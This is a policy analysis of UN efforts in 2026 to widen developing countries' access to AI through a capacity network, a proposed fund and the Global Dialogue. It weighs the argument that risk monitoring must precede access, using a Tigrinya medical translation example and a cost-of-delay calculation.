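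The network started on 5 July 2026 in Geneva, on the eve of the Global Dialogue. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), an account by one of the founding members, reports that the members are institutions from 19 countries and organisations. Institutions from Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India and Kenya were among those that signed the framework at the ceremony. At the launch, the members planned joint courses and wider use of open computing and data infrastructure, but the announcement did not specify how many people the network would train or how much computing power it would share.

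China has a prominent part in the network. The centre at Fudan says it led the planning of the temporary secretariat and the drafting of detailed rules, and prepared the network with institutions from Senegal, India and other countries. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat called for more concrete and lasting cooperation to meet developing countries' needs. Global Issues reports that more than 20 countries had nominated centres by 17 July.

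The fund is less advanced. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, part of the Global Digital Compact, records that governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists his suggestions, which include:

- bonds that raise money immediately against donors' future pledges
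- cancellation of a country's debt in return for spending on AI capacity
- joint financing with development banks, or of local companies with private investors
- grants that depend on reaching agreed results
- voluntary contributions from digital asset exchanges.

There is a good precedent for bonds, which have helped pay for Gavi's vaccines since 2006. They make money available sooner, but donors still have to pay it, with interest. Grants tied to results protect donors against waste, but they suit governments that can already run a project and measure its results. A ministry with three computer specialists might do better with a small payment in advance.

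In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and support for local AI industries. He said this was less than 1% of the yearly revenue of a single technology company, according to the United Nations text of his speech. By the Panel's figures, large American cloud companies expect to invest about $770 billion in 2026, or $3 billion about every day and a half.

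A $3 billion fund would provide about $25 million to each of the 118 countries that had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN, if it were divided equally among them. If a processor and its share of a server cost $40,000, each country could buy around 600 processors, before paying for electricity and staff. The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands. Alternatively, $25 million would train 5,000 people at $5,000 each. The fund could therefore pay for useful research and public services, but not for each country to build its own leading model.

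In mid-July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. It is not clear whether any government has pledged money since.

The UN also advises governments on AI. UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, the programme for an event on 21 September, announced a guided online platform to help governments write a national AI strategy with a budget. Lesotho was to be the first country to use it, starting with how to obtain computing power when energy and water are limited. The speakers listed for the session included the marketing chief of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the moderator was a Microsoft data centre director. Such companies know what a data centre costs, but they also have a commercial interest, so a government would want a second opinion on whether it needs a data centre.

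### Offers from China and the United States

China is also making offers. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

The next day President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. He also announced AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access to a Chinese AI weather warning system for 30 countries. These pledges appear in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026). They are more specific than anything the UN network announced at its launch, though still modest.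 Spread over about 130 developing countries, 5,000 places would give each country seven or eight a year.

The new organisation is only partly a rival to the UN. Brazil, China and Kazakhstan belong to it and also have centres in the UN network. Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. The organisation and the UN could still compete for experts and ministers' attention.

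The United States relies more on trade. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government with that view is unlikely to donate early to a UN fund.

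Competing offers of AI systems give a small country some bargaining power. But its hospitals may end up running on one supplier's system and its schools on another's, with no staff who can check either. Advisers with no product to sell could help the country compare the offers, and would cost the UN much less than a data centre.

### What the first Global Dialogue said about access

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres opened it by calling for wider access for the billions of people who cannot use AI. He also insisted that any future agreement put safety first, especially for children, as allAfrica (2026) reports.

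UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports the co-chairs' view that participants were beginning to agree that AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build "capacity, not access alone". The co-chairs also saw emerging agreement that lasting gaps in connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Their summary is close to the Panel's own finding.

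Agreement at this level is fairly easy because it doesn't commit anyone to pay. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for existing commitments to be backed by financing and measurable progress. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups took a broader view of capacity, urging governments to develop human rights expertise along with technical skills and institutions, and to strengthen the UN human rights office's ability to advise.

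The two requests fit together, but progress on the second is harder to measure. Counting a programme's training places and hours of computing time does not show whether they helped anyone. A better measure would be how many trainees still work on AI in their own countries two years later, and how many public systems have passed an independent test by then.

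## The argument that monitoring must come before access

Nobody can count the public systems that have passed an independent test until an agreed test exists and someone is able to run it. In 2024, Canales and colleagues went much further, proposing that UN risk monitoring and common standards come before a UN mechanism for access. The claim that monitoring must come first has at least three versions, and an argument for one may not support the others.

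### Three versions of the claim

1. Strict: the UN starts no access programme until it has a working system for monitoring AI risks.
2. Programme by programme: the UN may start a programme as soon as somebody is monitoring that programme.
3. Parallel: the UN builds monitoring and access at the same time, and uses what the monitors find to guide access.

Suppose a UN agency wants to give 2,000 rural nurses an AI assistant. Under the strict version, the agency would have to wait for a UN monitoring system, which might take years and might never cover nursing. Under the programme version, it could begin once it had a way to record the assistant's mistakes and a person with the authority to switch the assistant off. Under the parallel version, it could begin at once and adjust later, though patients would have little protection in the first months.

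The main conclusion of the 2024 civil society report is close to the strict version of the argument. Canales and colleagues write that a mechanism for access "must come after the development of a risk monitoring function" and after governments have coordinated standards based on human rights.

Other passages are milder. Canales and colleagues call adherence to technical standards an "accompanying pre-condition" for the transfer of AI technology, an odd phrase, since a pre-condition would come before the transfer rather than accompany it. Their model is the IAEA's conditions, which apply to each recipient, so this passage fits the programme version. They also want access to be "informed by" scanning and risk monitoring, a requirement that even the parallel version would satisfy.

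These passages are compatible if the strict order applies only to setting up a UN mechanism, such as a fund, and the milder rules apply to what the mechanism then does. On this reading, the proposal does not call for any government, charity or company to withhold AI from anyone.

Canales and colleagues did not think access was less urgent than monitoring. One reason they gave for putting it later was that governments did not yet agree, and they suggested that the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact could help governments reach agreement.

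### The evidence behind the order

Canales and colleagues sorted their 17 models by main function. Seven deal mainly with accountability, four with coordination, three with risk monitoring, two with research and only one, Gavi, with access. One of the 17, a proposed UN service to advise on human rights in digital technology, did not yet exist.

To study the effects on human rights, Canales and colleagues relied mainly on civil society publications, press reports, academic papers and court cases. They note that their study is not a full human rights impact assessment. They wanted the UN to carry one out before creating any new mechanism, presumably including a monitoring body.

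This is a fair basis for advice on how to design an institution, but a weak one for advice on timing. To test whether monitoring should come first, a researcher would compare the harm caused by bodies that monitored before they gave help with the harm caused by bodies that gave help first. Canales and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their list included only one access body, so they had little to compare.

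Some of their findings count against the strict version of the argument. They report that Gavi's emphasis on monitoring its own work makes it look more cost-effective to donors, which is an argument for monitoring each programme. They also argue that the controls of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, have burdened developing countries and vulnerable groups most. They blame this on the controls being punitive and inflexible, and on richer countries dominating both organisations. Controls imposed before access could have the same effect.

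### Five premises

Canales and colleagues do not set out their argument step by step. It seems to need these premises:

1. Access to AI can spread harm as well as benefit.
2. Only monitoring and common standards can show which of the two a programme is spreading.
3. Conditions are easier to set before a programme starts than afterwards.
4. Governments agree more readily on monitoring than on access, and monitoring suits the UN's strengths.
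5. Delaying access costs less than the harm that the delay prevents.

The last premise appears nowhere in the 2024 civil society report, but the strict version fails without it.

### Harm that the UN would add

Access to AI can spread harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers poorer countries more vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage. But the UN's decision should depend on how much harm a UN programme would add to what is happening anyway.

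ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months without help from the UN. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, whether or not the chatbot is fit to give such advice. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries facing a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. If the UN holds back, many people will use whatever companies offer, on the companies' terms.

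Defenders of putting monitoring first can reply that UN programmes differ from commercial apps, because a ministry may check a tool less carefully if the UN has paid for it, and a patient in a public hospital usually cannot choose another. This is a good reason to hold UN programmes to a higher standard than commercial products, but a weaker reason to have no programmes, since the ministry would then be left with products nobody has checked.

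Many uses of AI also carry little risk. It would be hard to justify delaying a statistics course, or an app that identifies crop diseases, until the UN can track loss of control over AI agents. Those who want monitoring first can reply that harmless tools can be put to new uses. Canales and colleagues warn of "mission creep" in technology transfer and mention privacy among the rights at stake. For example, a hospital might record patients' speech to improve a translation tool, and the police might later ask for the recordings.

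A short review before each programme could separate the statistics course from the recordings. Tools built for one task are also easier to review than general-purpose chatbots, because people can do fewer things with them.

### Evidence that comes only from use

The Panel supports part of the second premise. It warns that using AI without systematic monitoring, particularly in fields with no regulation, "risks harm where it is hard to detect". But there are other ways to detect harm. The Turkish school trial detected it by using a comparison group.

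The larger difficulty is that monitors need something to observe. The Panel reports that cash and food aid triggered by early warnings can improve people's diets and reduce skipped meals, with evidence from 12 countries. Researchers could collect that evidence only because the systems were already in use. Evidence of most local harms also comes only from use, because nobody can predict every way a tool will misread a dialect or clash with a clinic's routine.

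Laboratory tests and small pilots reduce this problem, and evidence from use does not require millions of users. But a pilot is still a form of access, so anyone who relies on pilots has accepted that some access must come before the monitors' results.

Monitoring also requires access. According to the Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. A laboratory in Nairobi cannot test a model without computing power, trained staff and permission to use the model. Read literally, the strict version would prevent the UN from providing these until its monitoring worked, but that monitoring would work badly without laboratories in places like Nairobi. The sensible solution is to count such help as part of building the monitoring system. Much of what developing countries mean by capacity-building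 would then count as monitoring rather than access.

### Conditions and finish lines

The third premise is the most convincing. A donor has the most influence before the first payment, and a ministry can leave a supplier most easily before it has moved its hospital records onto the supplier's system. Safeguards are harder to add later, when people already depend on the tool.

But a fund can attach conditions to a single programme, as the IAEA does with its assistance, even if the UN has no worldwide monitoring system. The premise therefore supports the programme version of the argument much better than the strict version.

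The strict version also needs a threshold for how much monitoring is enough, because monitoring is never complete. New models appear every few weeks, and a good set of indicators for 2026 may be out of date in 2027. A donor that did not want to pay for access could always point to another gap in the monitoring. Defenders could set a minimum in advance, for example a named office, ten indicators and two rounds of data. Canales and colleagues did not specify one, so it is unclear exactly when the UN would have met their condition.

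### Agreement among governments

Canales and colleagues thought monitoring and coordination suited the UN's strengths, such as exchanging information and building consensus. Governments' interest in AI has grown. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in September raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

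Events since 2024 only partly support the premise that governments agree more on monitoring than on access. They created the Panel by consensus, but only to assess research, and they have not agreed to report AI incidents to the UN. The UN's skill at building consensus also does not equip it to run a test laboratory.

Access also has a mixed record, because governments readily support it in general terms but are slow to pay for it. It can also divide them. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. According to the Russian state outlet Vesti, Russia had proposed the text, which calls for wider access for developing countries. Some governments may have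 been voting against Russia or against a larger UN role, so the result is weak evidence of their views on access.

Agreement also depends on trust. A country with little access to AI may see a foreign monitor as one more gatekeeper, and SWIFT and the Financial Action Task Force give it some reason to. It may then have little interest in reporting its failures, which would leave gaps in the data. Defenders can reply that monitoring protects these countries too, and that they can help to run it. That reply would be more persuasive if these countries already had the laboratories and staff to take part.

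### A translation tool for Tigrinya speakers

The Panel's report gives several examples of machine translation errors in medical Tigrinya. Systems have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". The examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, a 2025 study by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues.

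A UN agency might offer a translation tool to a clinic in northern Ethiopia where some doctors do not speak Tigrinya and much of the written material is in English. The insecticide error would frighten a patient, but it is so absurd that somebody might question it. Confusing gonorrhoea with diabetes is probably more dangerous, because both are common diagnoses and the sentence would sound reasonable. The patient might go home without the right drug and infect a partner.

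The poor quality has known causes. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a review of the field, found that most translation studies had fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences to learn from, and that omissions and mistranslations are frequent. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) adds that models may confuse Tigrinya with Amharic, which uses the same script but has a different grammar and vocabulary.

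Nigatu and colleagues found that errors most often occur with medical terms and descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language and differences in word order. They also tested interventions made before translation, which did not reduce clinical risk when the underlying model was poor. A clinic therefore could not make a bad tool safe just by telling its doctors to prepare their sentences more carefully.

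Under the strict version of this argument, the clinic would wait for the UN to build a monitoring system. That system might track cyberattacks and fraud for years without ever checking AI output in Tigrinya. Meanwhile, a doctor in a hurry might well use a free chatbot on a phone, and nobody would record its mistakes.

The programme version would work better here. The agency could start by having Tigrinya-speaking nurses write and check 500 typical sentences. In its summary of the Panel's November brief on capacity-building, UNIN recommends that countries use this kind of test with native speakers to assess systems in their own languages. If the tool made a dangerous error in one sentence out of 100, the test would almost certainly reveal at least one. If it made one in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that the test would find none.

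The agency would find the rarer errors only by using the tool. If three clinics each translated 100 sentences a day and one sentence in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, such an error would occur roughly every three days. The agency could allow the tool to translate appointment times and simple instructions but not diagnoses, keep an interpreter on call, and have a Tigrinya speaker review each day's translations. It could also agree in advance to stop the pilot after two dangerous errors in a month.

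The Panel likewise concludes that AI is not ready for high-stakes use unless people have adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. This condition applies to each tool, so a clinic could meet it without a global monitoring system. Such a system would still help afterwards by passing the clinic's list of dangerous terms to hospitals that use the same model in other languages.

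### How long it pays to wait

The fifth premise compares two losses, so a simple calculation can show when it holds. Waiting *d* months pays if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *d* × *B*

where *p* is the chance that the programme would cause serious harm, *q* is the share of that harm that monitoring prevents, *H* is the size of the harm, and *B* is the benefit that people lose with each month of delay. *H* and *B* must be in the same unit, such as years of healthy life.

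In an invented example, a translation programme in 100 clinics has a 10% chance of causing serious harm of 1,000 units. Monitoring would prevent 60% of that harm, so the expected harm prevented is 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000, or 60 units. Each month of waiting forfeits 10 units of benefit, so waiting for monitoring does more good than harm only if it takes less than six months.

The limit is very sensitive to the assumptions:

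| Change to the example | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| The chance of harm is 0.02 | 1.2 months |
| The chance of harm is 0.3 | 18 months |
| The clinics have no other interpreter, so the monthly benefit is 60 | 1 month |
| Nobody can undo the harm, which grows to 10,000 | 60 months |

The last row resembles the release of a dangerous open model, and the row above it resembles a clinic in urgent need, so no single waiting period could suit both. By December 2026, 32 months had passed since the civil society proposal, and the UN still had no system for monitoring AI risks. Of the cases in the table, only the irreversible one would justify a wait that long.

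*q* should include only the harm that waiting prevents. If monitors who started work on launch day could prevent half of the harm, waiting would raise the share prevented from 0.5 to 0.6. The extra 0.1 is worth 10 units, so the limit falls from six months to one. This is the main reason the programme version often beats the strict one.

A pilot changes the answer again when monitors can learn only by seeing the tool in use. Suppose that monitors who have never seen it in a clinic could prevent only a fifth of the harm. Waiting without a pilot would then be worth 20 units and would justify a delay of only two months. If a pilot in five of the 100 clinics taught monitors enough to prevent 60% of the harm in the other 95, it would prevent 57 units (0.1 × 0.6 × 950). Each month of delay would lose 9.5 units, because the five pilot clinics would already have the tool.

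| Choice for the first four months | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in all 100 clinics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, with no use anywhere | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Run a pilot in five clinics | 57 | 38 | +19 |

The calculation includes no extra protection for the five pilot clinics, so their patients face the same risk as under an immediate launch. The monitors learn what to look for from the mistakes made there. Keeping an interpreter on call would cost little compared with the value of that information.

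Another limit of the rule is that nobody knows *p* for a new tool, so the result depends on a guess. The rule also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A government may reasonably regard a death caused by its own tool as worse than one it failed to prevent, which would raise *H* and lengthen the wait. The calculation is still useful because it requires supporters of delay to estimate the losses from delay, which Canales and colleagues did not do.

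### What developing countries have asked for

Most of the countries waiting for access would be developing countries. They negotiate mainly through the Group of 77 and China (G77), the bloc of 134 states that Oweke represented. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) says the group represents two thirds of the world's nations. In six statements on the Panel and the Global Dialogue between January 2025 and July 2026, the group neither endorsed nor rejected the order proposed in 2024. It asked for governance and access together, and emphasized access more.

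When the talks on the Panel opened in January 2025, the G77 began with the digital divide. According to its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), the Panel should inform governments so that they can take advantage of AI. In August, when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77 put capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities. In September 2025 it described the Panel as a source of impartial advice "towards fair, equitable, enabling, and inclusive access to AI", and it repeated the idea in its February 2026 statement on the appointment of the members. In these statements, the G77 treats scientific assessment as a tool for widening access and never suggests that access should wait for it.

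The group has also asked for safeguards. In a statement of 8 May 2026, it warned that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks". It wanted AI to be lawful and verifiable, and each country to analyse the risks using UNESCO's principles. It was worried about surveillance and manipulation. It also wanted measures that restrict the flow of technology to be examined carefully, because they could widen the divide. A strict requirement that monitoring come before access could easily be seen as such a measure.

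The group came closest to addressing whether monitoring should come before access at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. In a statement delivered by Uruguay, it said, "We have established the institutions", and called implementation the next challenge. It said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It accepted that human oversight and safeguards against bias are essential, but wanted practical support so that every country could apply them.

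Read as a reply to the 2024 proposal, this implies that the UN has met the condition and access can begin. That is correct for scientific assessment but not for monitoring.

Others from these countries also want both. South Centre asked the Dialogue to strengthen the governance of training data and treat that data as a sovereign resource. It also asked for more finance for infrastructure. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), civil society groups called for an approach to AI that is led by the global South, is based on human rights and respects environmental limits. At the end of September, developing nations again called for a greater role in shaping the rules for AI, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News.

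The G77's May statement calls for stronger safeguards than the United States would accept from the UN, but the group resists having to wait for safeguards that others design. The dispute is therefore not one between cautious rich countries and poor countries in a hurry. The bloc is also too large to speak for every member's priorities, and a country with hardly any AI industry may differ from China on what it needs first.

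### What the UN did instead

The UN's approach closely matches the parallel version of the argument, not the strict order. In a single resolution, the General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue, put access on the Dialogue's agenda and stressed that the work of both bodies "will contribute to informing and improving capacity-building efforts".

Plans for access had started earlier. The Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing options (UN, 2025) is dated 2 July 2025, eight weeks before the Panel existed. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a former member of the Advisory Body, said at the India AI Impact Summit that the network of AI centres had been conceived alongside the Panel and the Dialogue. By then 14 countries had nominated institutions, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

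| Date | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | | Assembly resolution on capacity-building |
| September 2024 | Governments decide to create the Panel | Governments ask for financing options |
| July 2025 | | Report on financing options |
| August 2025 | Assembly creates the Panel | Access goes on the Dialogue's agenda |
| February 2026 | Assembly appoints the Panel's members | Guterres sets a target of $3 billion for the fund |
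| July 2026 | Panel's first report | Launch of the network |
| November 2026 | Panel's brief on capacity-building | |

In the parallel version, evidence should guide access, but there has been little opportunity for that so far. The network started four days after the Panel's first report and more than four months before the brief on capacity-building, so its founders must have settled most of their plans without either. Common standards are also missing, and in November Guterres called only for talks about them.

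These events do not show that Canales and colleagues were wrong to warn about access that spreads harm, because the UN has so far provided too little access to test the warning. A better test would come if the fund began paying for AI in hospitals and welfare offices while the UN still had no way to learn what went wrong there.

The resolution would allow that, because the Assembly only encouraged UN agencies, within their own mandates and resources, to "take into consideration" what the Panel and the Dialogue contribute. An agency could hand out a translation tool without first reading the Panel's page on Tigrinya.
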